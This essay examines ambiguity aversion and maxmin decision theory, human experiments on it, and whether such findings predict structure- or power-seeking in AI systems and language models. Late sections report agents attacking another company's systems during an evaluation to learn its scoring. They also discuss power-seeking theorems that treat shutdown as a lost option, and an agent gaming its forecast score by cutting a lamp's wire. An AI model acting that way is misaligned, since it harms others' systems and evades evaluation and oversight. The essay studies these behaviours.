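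Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent chooses as if it followed this rule exactly when its preferences meet five conditions. Three of them are standard, such as ranking all options consistently. The other two are specific to the theory:

- Certainty-independence: if the agent prefers one option to another, it still does after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome.
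- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

The second condition allows for hedging, which means combining bets so that one does well when the other does badly.

The conditions restrict which options an agent picks, not how it feels, so an anxious person and a computer program without feelings could both meet them. Gilboa and Schmeidler also connect their rule to a criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for problems where the experimenter has no prior probabilities. A statistician can use that criterion without being bothered by uncertainty.

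### One urn and three agents

An urn holds red and black balls. The share of red, *p*, lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent can bet on either colour and win 100 if a ball of that colour comes out, or take a sure 40. Its utility is linear in money, so 80 is worth twice as much to it as 40.

Before choosing, the agent can buy either information, predictability or power. If it buys information, it learns *p*. If it buys predictability, somebody resets *p* to exactly 0.5. If it buys power, it has *p* set to 0.8 and can then bet on red.

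The agent values a whole plan, such as "learn *p*, then bet on the more common colour", before it learns anything. It calculates each plan's expected utility under the probabilities least favourable to that plan, then chooses the plan with the highest result. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) uses the same approach. The most the agent will pay is the value of its best plan with the purchase minus the value of its best plan without it.

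**A maxmin agent without a coin** values each bet at its worst case. That is *p* = 0.2 for red and *p* = 0.8 for black, so either bet is worth 20. The agent therefore takes the sure sum and starts at 40.

If the agent can learn *p* and then bet on the more common colour, its chance of winning is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is never below 0.5. The plan is therefore worth 50 to the agent, and it will pay up to 10 for the information. It will also pay up to 10 to fix *p* at 0.5, since that makes a bet worth 50. Fixing *p* at 0.8 makes a bet on red worth 80, so the agent will pay up to 40 for that.

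A maxmin agent with a fair coin can bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Its chance of winning is then ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, whatever *p* is, so the bet is worth 50 before the agent buys anything. Favouring one colour would lower the worst case.

Learning *p* leaves the worst case at 50, so the agent will pay nothing for it. It will also pay nothing to fix *p* at 0.5. Fixing *p* at 0.8 raises the value from 50 to 80, so the agent will pay up to 30 for that.

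Suppose an expected-utility agent considers every value of *p* between 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely. The average is 0.5, so a bet on either colour is worth 50. If the agent learns *p* before betting, it can choose the more common colour. Its chance of winning is then equally likely to be any value between 0.5 and 0.8, which averages 0.65. This raises the value of the bet to 65, so the agent will pay up to 15 for the information. It will pay nothing to fix *p* at 0.5, since the bet would still be worth 50, and up to 30 to fix *p* at 0.8, which would make the bet worth 80.

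| Agent | Starts at | Pays to learn *p* | Pays to fix *p* at 0.5 | Pays to fix *p* at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, no coin | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Maxmin, fair coin | 50 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Expected utility, uniform prior | 50 | 15 | 0 | 30 |

Only the maxmin agent without a coin pays to fix *p* at 0.5. The expected-utility agent already thinks it has an even chance of winning, so it gains nothing from fixing *p*. This holds even if the agent is risk-averse, because a bet has only two outcomes, 0 and 100, and fixing *p* doesn't change the overall chance of either.

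All three agents pay for power. The agent without a coin pays the most, 40, but only 10 of that is to escape unknown odds. Like the other two agents, it pays 30 to raise the chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. So an agent that buys influence over the outcome may just want to win. Offering to fix the odds at 50-50 is a much better test of ambiguity aversion.

Both maxmin agents pay less for information than the expected-utility agent. They value information only by what it adds in the worst case, which is *p* = 0.5, where knowing *p* doesn't help them choose a colour. The agent without a coin therefore pays the same to learn *p* as to fix it at 0.5, even though learning *p* would give it a better chance of winning at every other value.

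How much the expected-utility agent would pay to learn *p* depends on its prior. It would pay nothing if it were certain that *p* is 0.5, but 30 if it thought *p* was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Ambiguity aversion can therefore lower the value of information, but some expected-utility agents would pay no more than a maxmin agent.

### When a coin is a hedge

The coin completely changes the maxmin agent's prices. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used this kind of coin toss in 1961 to argue that ambiguity aversion is unreasonable, since anyone with a coin can turn unknown odds into known ones.

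Whether the coin helps depends on the order in which the agent considers the two uncertainties. If it treats *p* as settled before the coin lands, the argument works and the bet is worth 50. If it instead considers each result of the toss separately and assumes the worst about the urn each time, the bet on red is worth 20 after heads and the bet on black is worth 20 after tails. The coin is then useless, so the agent takes the sure 40 and pays the prices in the first row of the table.

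Neither view is obviously wrong, because whether the coin helps depends on when the urn is filled. If a dishonest croupier fills it after seeing how the coin lands, the agent should assume the worst each time. The coin does protect the agent if he filled the urn beforehand, since he couldn't match its contents to the toss.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, a mixture of two bets counts as a hedge because its lottery comes after the uncertain event. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren later derived the maxmin rule for choices with no built-in lotteries, so an agent can follow the rule without having a way to randomize or treating randomization as a hedge.

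People seem to differ in whether they will give up money to avoid unknown odds. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, ran an experiment with 434 participants and two bags, each holding two poker chips. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and the other held an unknown mix. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one. Among participants who picked a colour and then made a single choice of bag, half chose the known bag, accepting a prize 20 cents smaller to avoid the unknown odds.

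The other participants chose a bag for each colour, and a die roll determined which choice would count. Someone who chooses the unknown bag both times has an even chance of winning €10.20 whatever the bag contains, so the die works like Raiffa's coin. Only 25 to 29 per cent of these participants chose the known bag for both colours. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse people used the die as a hedge, while the others treated each choice separately.

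The most common combination was the unknown bag both times, as hedging predicts. People picking at random would also produce the 50 and 25 per cent figures, but they would choose all four combinations of bags equally often. Whether the die was rolled before or after the chips were drawn made no detectable difference.

### Information that does harm

Learning something can leave an ambiguity-averse agent worse off if it reconsiders its plan afterwards. This can't happen to an agent that evaluates its plan in advance and sticks to it, because it can always plan to ignore what it learns.

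Suppose a clerk tosses the coin for the agent, writes "red" or "black" on a betting slip, and seals it in an envelope. The sealed slip gives an even chance of winning whatever *p* is, so it is worth 50. If the agent opens the envelope and finds "red", the worst case is *p* = 0.2 and the slip is worth only 20. It would rather swap the slip for the sure 40, and would do the same if it found "black". An agent that foresees this would pay up to 10 to keep the envelope shut.

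This agent uses full Bayesian updating, revising every probability in its set when it gets news and then applying the maxmin rule again. The coin gives no information about the urn, so *p* still ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent wants to keep the slip before opening the envelope and to give it up afterwards, a reversal economists call dynamic inconsistency. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) finds the same conflict in a two-player game, between the move a player would commit to in advance and the move he would make on his turn.

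Other people can exploit the inconsistency. *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2020) revisited a model in which a sender gains by sending deliberately ambiguous messages to a receiver. When both follow the maxmin rule, the extra gain from ambiguity comes entirely from the receiver's dynamic inconsistency.

One remedy is to enlarge the set of probabilities until it is "rectangular", meaning that it includes every combination of beliefs the agent might hold after each possible piece of news. For the betting slip, the agent would have to allow that *p* is 0.2 if the slip says "red" and 0.8 if it says "black". The sealed slip is then worth only 20, and opening it doesn't lower that value. This makes the agent consistent, but it loses its hedge and has to allow for a link between the coin and the urn that it has no reason to believe in. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and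 Subjective Rationality* (2020) gives another example in which restoring consistency for an agent that expects news increases the ambiguity it perceives.

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, looked for this effect in people. Their urn held 21 balls: five green balls marked 1, five blue balls marked 2, and eleven others that were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4. A bet on "3 or 4" therefore has an 11 in 21 chance of winning. If a participant learns that the ball is green, her chance could be anywhere from zero, if all eleven unknown balls are blue, to 11 in 16, if they are all green. Learning that the ball is blue also makes the odds unknown.

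Participants chose between betting without knowing the colour and betting on an identical urn after learning it. Betting after learning the colour paid 50 cents more whatever the result. An expected-utility agent that sees no reason to expect more green balls than blue would take the extra money, because the colour doesn't change its chance of winning. Yet 62 per cent of participants preferred not to know, and this choice correlated with ambiguity aversion. In the published version, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko explain that information can have a negative value when it makes hedging impossible.

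Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) found less support for the standard models. Participants bet on an urn with known odds and received a message whose truth depended on a draw from an Ellsberg urn. Under the usual updating rules, the message should widen the set of probabilities and make ambiguity-averse people value the bet less, but their valuations didn't change. So people may avoid some information that creates ambiguity, but they don't reliably update in the way that makes information harmful to a maxmin agent.

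### The range of odds and the safe option

The prices also depend on how much the agent doesn't know. The next table varies the range of *p* and keeps the sure payoff at 40. The expected-utility agent again treats every value in the range as equally likely.

| Range of *p* | Maxmin, no coin: pays to learn *p* | Maxmin, no coin: pays to fix *p* at 0.5 | Expected utility: pays to learn *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
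| 0.45 to 0.55 | 5 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 25 |

With the narrowest range, the maxmin agent pays twice as much for information as the expected-utility agent. Its worst case is a 45 per cent chance of winning, so it values the bet at 45, and learning *p* raises that to 50. With wider ranges it pays no more than 10, because the sure 40 limits how badly it can do. The expected-utility agent keeps paying more as the range widens, because a lopsided urn becomes more likely and knowing which way it leans is valuable. Ambiguity aversion therefore raises the value of information when the agent knows the odds fairly well and lowers it when the agent knows little.

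In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the range of probabilities in the formula comes from the agent's own preferences, so it doesn't have to match the physical facts. An agent told that *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.8 may choose as if it lay between 0.4 and 0.6.

For the maxmin agent with no coin, demand for predictability depends on the safe option as well as on its attitude to ambiguity. Without the sure 40, it would value its starting position at 20, and would pay 30 to learn *p*, 30 to fix *p* at 0.5 and 60 to fix *p* at 0.8. If the safe option were worth 50 or more, it would pay nothing to learn *p* or to fix *p* at 0.5. The other two agents never take the sure 40, so removing it would not change what they would pay.

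### How far people fit the rule

Economists often describe ambiguity aversion as a basic fact about people. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues tested this more thoroughly than a two-urn experiment can in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026). They analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices, dividing a budget among three accounts whose prices kept changing. Only one account would pay out. The first had a known one-in-three chance, and the other two had unknown chances that added up to two in three. Participants who disliked ambiguity could protect themselves by putting equal amounts in the two accounts with unknown chances.

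For comparison, Dembo and colleagues used 168 people from their companion study, *Ever since Allais* (2026), who did the same task knowing that each account had a one-in-three chance of paying out. They scored how closely each person's choices fitted expected utility. A score of 0.95 means that shrinking every budget by 5 per cent would remove all conflicts with the theory.

The scores were about as high under uncertainty as under risk, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups (*p* = .23). If unknown odds generally made people depart from expected utility, the scores should have been lower under uncertainty.

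But expected utility didn't fit especially well in either group. Under uncertainty, only 28.6 per cent of people scored above 0.9. When Dembo and colleagues allowed models with several sets of probabilities, the figure rose to 68.2 per cent. A looser theory always fits at least as well as a stricter one, so they also simulated people who followed a single set of probabilities with random errors. The looser theory improved the fit more for the real participants than for the simulated ones, which suggests that many of the real participants responded to ambiguity.

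The average response was mild. Dembo and colleagues estimated a weight, α, that each person put on the worse of the two uncertain outcomes. An α of 1 means considering only the worst case, and an α of 0.5 gives expected utility. The typical value was slightly above 0.5, and nearly everyone was below 0.65. (When several values fitted a person equally well, they used the one closest to 0.5.)

If people applied these weights to the urn with *p* between 0.2 and 0.8, they would value a bet at 20α + 80(1 − α). At α = 0.55 that is 47, so they would turn down the sure 40 and pay only 3 to fix *p* at 0.5. Even at α = 0.65, they would value the bet at 41, still more than the sure 40. The comparison is rough because the experiment used different odds and didn't assume that utility is linear in money, but it suggests that few people would behave like the maxmin agent in the first row of the first table.

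The α model described 42.9 per cent of participants better than a model that treats all three accounts as equally likely to pay but doesn't require expected utility. The second model was better for 44.8 per cent, and the two tied for the rest.

The experiment may understate ambiguity aversion because it paid participants for one round chosen at random. In Baillon and colleagues' experiment, random payment roughly halved the share of people who showed ambiguity aversion. Dembo and colleagues reply that participants would find it very hard to hedge across 50 different budgets seen one at a time. Even in Baillon and colleagues' simplest test, only half of the participants paid to avoid unknown odds. Ambiguity aversion is common enough to need explaining, but it varies too much between people and with how researchers ask the question to count as a settled human trait.

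## Whether the human findings carry over to artificial agents

If ambiguity aversion varies so much among people, it is a weak link between human psychology and machines. One tempting argument relies on it all the same:

- People who lack control seek structure.
- They do so because they dislike uncertainty.
- Machines that avoid unknown odds dislike uncertainty too.
- Such machines would therefore also seek order, hierarchy or power.

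### Where the argument breaks

The claim that people who lack control seek structure is shaky but not refuted. The pooled average effect is above zero after correction for publication bias, but the closest large replications failed. Surveys link low control to belief in God in the United States and to conspiracy beliefs, but the argument depends on lost control causing structure-seeking, and the evidence for causation is weaker than the evidence for correlation.

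Some evidence supports the claim that a dislike of uncertainty drives the effect. In the 2015 experiments on emotions, hope produced the effect as well as fear did, which suggests that uncertainty mattered more than feeling bad. But the uncertainty in those experiments wasn't ambiguity in the economist's sense. An ambiguity-averse agent doesn't object to chance itself and will bet on a fair roulette wheel. According to compensatory control theory, randomness itself troubles people, and the Amsterdam students who lost control turned against a theory of evolution because it gave chance a large role.

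The claim that machines share the human motive has the most serious flaw, because it uses "dislike uncertainty" in two senses. In people, the phrase refers to a motive that reassurance can weaken. Participants in the 2008 experiments on patterns stopped seeing extra images once they had thought about a value they cherished. A machine that follows maxmin expected utility dislikes uncertainty only in the sense that it ranks options by their worst case, and thinking about a cherished value wouldn't change that ranking.

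The conclusion also goes further than the human findings support. People in these experiments mostly endorsed somebody else's power, such as God's, the government's or a boss's. A machine that copied them would defer to authority. Of the four strategies for restoring control, only bolstering one's own agency resembles seeking power.

### A comforting belief is worth nothing to a worst-case agent

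The mother who believes that God directs her son's illness may feel better, although the belief doesn't cure him. Much of the compensation that psychologists have studied similarly restores a feeling by changing what a person believes.

A maxmin agent can't profit in the same way. The agent without a coin from the previous section can bet on an urn where between 20 and 80 per cent of the balls are red, or take a sure 40. Suppose an engineer offers to edit its memory for free, so that it becomes certain that 80 per cent are red. It would then bet on red and value the bet at 80. But it has to judge the offer by the probabilities it holds now, and in the worst case only 20 per cent of the balls are red. The edit is therefore worth 20 to it, and it would pay up to 20 to avoid the edit and take the sure 40 instead.

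An ambiguity-averse machine would give something up for things that really improve its worst case, such as learning the mix of balls in the urn, finding a hedge or having somebody refill the urn. A person who has lost control can do all of these too, but may also settle for believing that the mix is fine.

However, some ambiguity-averse agents avoid information, like the one that would pay to leave an envelope sealed. That agent resembles a patient who won't open a letter from the hospital, but it is protecting a hedge that it expects to abandon if it reads the slip, and its beliefs about the urn stay as accurate as before.

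### An agent that would profit from a dull world

The memory edit is worthless to the agent because its payoff depends on the balls. If designers instead reward an agent for something closer to its own beliefs, the edit can become worthwhile.

Suppose an agent watches a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off each minute. Every minute it forecasts the probability that the lamp will be on, and loses points equal to the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 for on, 0 for off). Its best forecast is 0.5, which loses 0.25 points a minute. If it cuts the lamp's wire, it can forecast darkness with certainty and lose nothing. It can also avoid losing points by pointing its camera at a blank wall. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the dark-room problem, and use it as an objection to the theory that brains work by minimising prediction error.

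Such an agent could also score better with a simpler view of the world if its designers penalize complexity. Suppose the lamp is on 60 per cent of the time on Tuesdays. Remembering this cuts the Tuesday penalty from 0.25 to 0.24, which saves an average of about 0.0014 points a minute over the week. If the complexity penalty for storing the rule is larger than that, the agent scores better without the rule.

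This is the nearest thing to a structure-seeking machine, and it is a counterexample to the claim that machines have no use for order as such. But it seeks order because of its reward, and would do so without being ambiguity-averse or having lost control of anything. It also gains nothing from believing in patterns that aren't there. If it became certain that a random lamp strictly alternates, it would be wrong half the time, and its penalty would double to 0.5.

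### Copying people without sharing their motives

Language models might behave like people without sharing their motives, because they learn from what people write. After a story about helplessness, a model may produce "everything happens for a reason" because human authors often do. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, suspect that training on people's ratings of answers strengthens the resemblance.

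Researchers gave twelve language models sixteen classic questions from psychology. On the six questions about preferences, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, and its successor, Claude 3 Opus, to four. On the ten questions about beliefs, which included the gambler's fallacy, larger and newer models were more often correct, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right.

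This is a problem for the imitation argument, because seeing patterns, trusting in God and suspecting conspiracies are all matters of belief. If capable models copy human preferences but not human errors of belief, they may not copy the most distinctive parts of compensatory control. However, the test questions are textbook ones whose correct answers are widely available online, so a model may answer them correctly without being less prone to false beliefs in general.

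Models don't copy every human preference either. People usually demand more to give up a mug than they would pay for it. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the reverse in every model they tested. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, would sell household items for $5.17 on average but pay $7.89 for them.

Bini and colleagues also told models to think like rational investors and then added a summary of research on human biases. With the summary, the share of rational answers to questions about gains and losses fell by 29 percentage points, although the summary was meant to help. The share of human-like answers rose by about 20 points, though less reliably, so reading about a bias may lead a model to show it.

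A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of the 2008 experiments on compensatory control, and far more pages describe the original findings than the failed replications. When tested, a model that imitates this writing could show a stronger effect than people do, or an effect that people don't have at all.

### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

Tak and colleagues gave their models a choice between two urns. In a typical question, a model could win $30 by drawing a red ball, either from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from one with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. They varied the prize and the order of the options. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, but an Olmo3-7B model tuned to follow instructions chose mostly according to the order of the options, and Qwen3-8B chose erratically.

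| | Models | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 | Known or unknown urn, with a prize for red | Known urn nearly every time in most models |
| Bini and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B | Known or unknown urn, with a prize first for red and then for black | Known urn both times in all 400 answers |

People's answers vary much more. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites Oechssler and Roomets's review of 39 experiments, in which the median share of ambiguity-averse participants was 59 per cent. But a hundred identical answers from GPT-4 are more like one person answering a hundred times than a hundred people giving the same answer. The four models that Bini and colleagues questioned also date from 2023 and 2024, so later models may answer differently.

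Neither question can show that these results reflect extreme ambiguity aversion. When only red wins a prize, a model that puts the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn slightly below one half should choose the known urn. Offering a prize for each colour in turn rules out this explanation, but the prizes were the same for both urns, so a model that puts the chance of red at exactly one half loses nothing by choosing the known urn twice. Any small tendency to break ties that way, such as picking whichever option has more numbers in it, would make it choose the known urn 100 per cent of the time. Baillon and colleagues dealt with this problem in their experiment on people by paying 20 cents more for the unknown bag.

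Even in people, an Ellsberg-style choice may be weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than economists have assumed. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) reports an experiment in which that choice was worse than the alternative whatever happened. Classical models of ambiguity aversion never allow such a choice, yet participants made it just as often as usual. Ambiguity aversion may therefore not be the reason for the choice in the ordinary version of the experiment either.

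Tak and colleagues also tried to make their models sad, since some research finds that sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity. They either prompted a model to act sad or added a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activity. The internal change made Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B choose the known urn less often, as in people, but the prompt made Qwen3-4B choose it slightly more often. A researcher who wanted to make a model "feel" a lack of control would have to choose between the same two methods, which might give opposite results.

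Another reason for caution is that a model's choice of urn may partly be a guess about which answer the questioner expects. Even when the question was simply whether it preferred to receive $20 or $30, one model wrote at length about what the user might be testing, concluded that it should say "Indifferent", and then answered $30.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, also gave urn gambles to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to measure how closely their choices followed expected utility as he varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. He states that his method can't test for ambiguity aversion, because it assumes that each model acts on a single set of probabilities. He also found that it is hard to tell from choices under uncertainty whether an agent's beliefs or its values explain what it picks. Researchers studying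 a model's attitude to ambiguity will have the same difficulty unless they design their questions to separate beliefs from values.

Even if a better questionnaire found strong ambiguity aversion, that wouldn't be evidence of structure-seeking. The theory's riskiest claim is that losing control makes people want order in unrelated areas. In the urn task, nobody takes control away from the model before it chooses, and the known odds are part of the bet itself.

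### False causes and losing bets

Some researchers have tested models on illusions like those in the human experiments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, looked for the illusion of causality, in which people believe without evidence that one thing causes another. They wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients and whether each patient had taken a treatment and recovered. Recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. For example, 20 of 50 treated patients might recover, and 20 of 50 untreated ones. The model took the role of a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

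| | Median rating | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 20.5% |

Prior knowledge of real drugs can't explain this, because invented treatments for invented diseases were rated at least as highly as paracetamol for fever. Correct answers to the textbook questions also didn't guarantee correct judgments here, since Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly but usually reported an effect where the data showed none.

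The ratings may exaggerate the illusion, since a model that avoids the ends of a scale will never answer 0. Carro and colleagues mention this possibility, and they had no human participants for comparison. More importantly for compensatory control, they didn't vary how much control the models had. The models may just be bad at comparing two proportions in a long list, which wouldn't involve a need for order.

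Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, did vary one kind of control, the choice of how much to bet. Six models started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time, so each bet lost 10 per cent on average. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. Depending on the model, between 0 and 3 per cent of the fixed-bet games ended in bankruptcy, compared with 5 to 72 per cent of the variable-bet games.

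Larger bets bankrupt a player faster, so Lee and colleagues tested the size of the bet separately from the freedom to change it. Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when every bet was $70, and in 5 per cent when it chose a bet of up to $70 once and had to keep it. When it could choose a new bet of up to $70 each round, it went bankrupt in 85 per cent. It usually stopped after its first loss when the bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the bet.

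Choosing a stake gives a player real control over how much it loses, and the model could have used that control to lose less, so its behavior doesn't clearly show the illusion of control that Langer described in lottery players. Lee and colleagues did find language suggesting a belief in patterns, and other distorted reasoning, in the same high-risk conditions. If anything, that runs against compensatory control, which predicts more imaginary patterns when an agent has *less* control. But it is only weak evidence, because longer games give a model more losses to explain.

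The gambling results also suggest that a model's questionnaire answers may not predict how it acts. Tak and colleagues found that models almost always chose the urn with known odds, and they don't mention the Llama 3.1 models they tested among the exceptions. Yet Llama 3.1 8B lost all its money in 72 per cent of the slot-machine games where it could choose its stake. Half of the prompts left out the probabilities, and an agent that avoided unknown odds would have quit those games.

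### What is useful to almost any agent

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that had attacked another company's systems during a security evaluation seemed mainly motivated to understand how the evaluation was scored. The usefulness of that information explains their behaviour at least as well as a need for predictability does. Suppose an agent thinks two scoring rules are equally likely, and each rewards a different answer. The agent succeeds half the time if it guesses and every time if it finds out the rule first. An expected-utility agent with no aversion to ambiguity would therefore give up as much as half the reward to find out.

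Power can be useful in much the same way. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power roughly as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best course of action for most possible goals is to keep more options open. For example, a road might fork, with one destination to the left and three to the right. If an agent is equally likely to prefer any of the four, its favourite lies to the right three times out of four. An agent whose favourite is there will turn right whether or not it fears uncertainty. Being switched off is like taking the left branch, because it rules out nearly everything else.

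The theorem covers only agents that pursue their goals perfectly, and it counts possible goals but does not show which ones training will produce. For example, an agent trained to want the destination on the left will turn left. Turner has since warned against treating the result as evidence about how trained systems will behave. Keeping an option open is also much milder than taking control of other people.

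In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow analysed randomly chosen desires using decision theory and reached a more modest conclusion. He found a bias towards choices that leave more options for later and towards choices that leave less to chance, but not towards acquiring resources. He thought these biases gave at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

His finding about chance comes closest to a machine preference for predictability. To see where such a preference comes from, suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin flip between them. The flip is worth the average of the two, so it can never be better than the outcome the agent prefers. Ambiguity aversion plays no part, because the odds are fully known.

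These arguments would hold even if every experiment on compensatory control were wrong. They predict that an agent will value clear rules when it can use them to get what it wants, as an employee values a published path to promotion, and will be indifferent to order that doesn't help it. An agent with a general love of order would value order even when it didn't help.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

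That difference suggests a test. In the first part, half the agents play a game in which their moves decide whether they win. Each remaining agent is paired with one of these players and gets the same sequence of wins and losses whatever it does. Both groups therefore win equally often, but only the first has control over the outcome.

In the second part, every agent picks a colour to bet on in a sealed container with an unknown mix of two colours. It can then use some of its points to make one of several changes. The table shows what each kind of agent should do if a change takes few points.

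| What the agent can buy | Only wants points | Averse to ambiguity | Compensates for lost control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 80 per cent chance of winning | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| An even chance in place of the unknown one | Doesn't buy | Buys, unless it has hedged | May buy, more often after losing control |
| A regular pattern on an unrelated screen | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Buys, more often after losing control |

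Letting the agent pick its colour first rules out simple pessimism as an explanation for buying even odds. An expected-utility agent will pick the colour it thinks more likely, so it will believe it already has at least an even chance and has no reason to give up points for one. Charging points also removes the ties that undermine the urn questionnaires. A refusal to buy even odds would be harder to interpret, because an ambiguity-averse agent that picked its colour at random might believe the random choice had already hedged its bet.

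The researchers should first run the experiment on simple programs that follow known rules, including maxmin without a hedge, expected utility, and a rule written to buy patterns after losing control. If they can't distinguish these programs by their purchases, they can't learn anything about a language model from its purchases. They should then give the language models a new story without urns, so that the models can't repeat a textbook answer.

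If a language model bought more patterns after losing control, it might be copying descriptions of people in its training data. Researchers could test this by showing some copies of the model an invented article claiming that people who lose control want *less* order. If those copies stopped buying patterns, that would suggest the model had been imitating a description rather than acting on a need for order.
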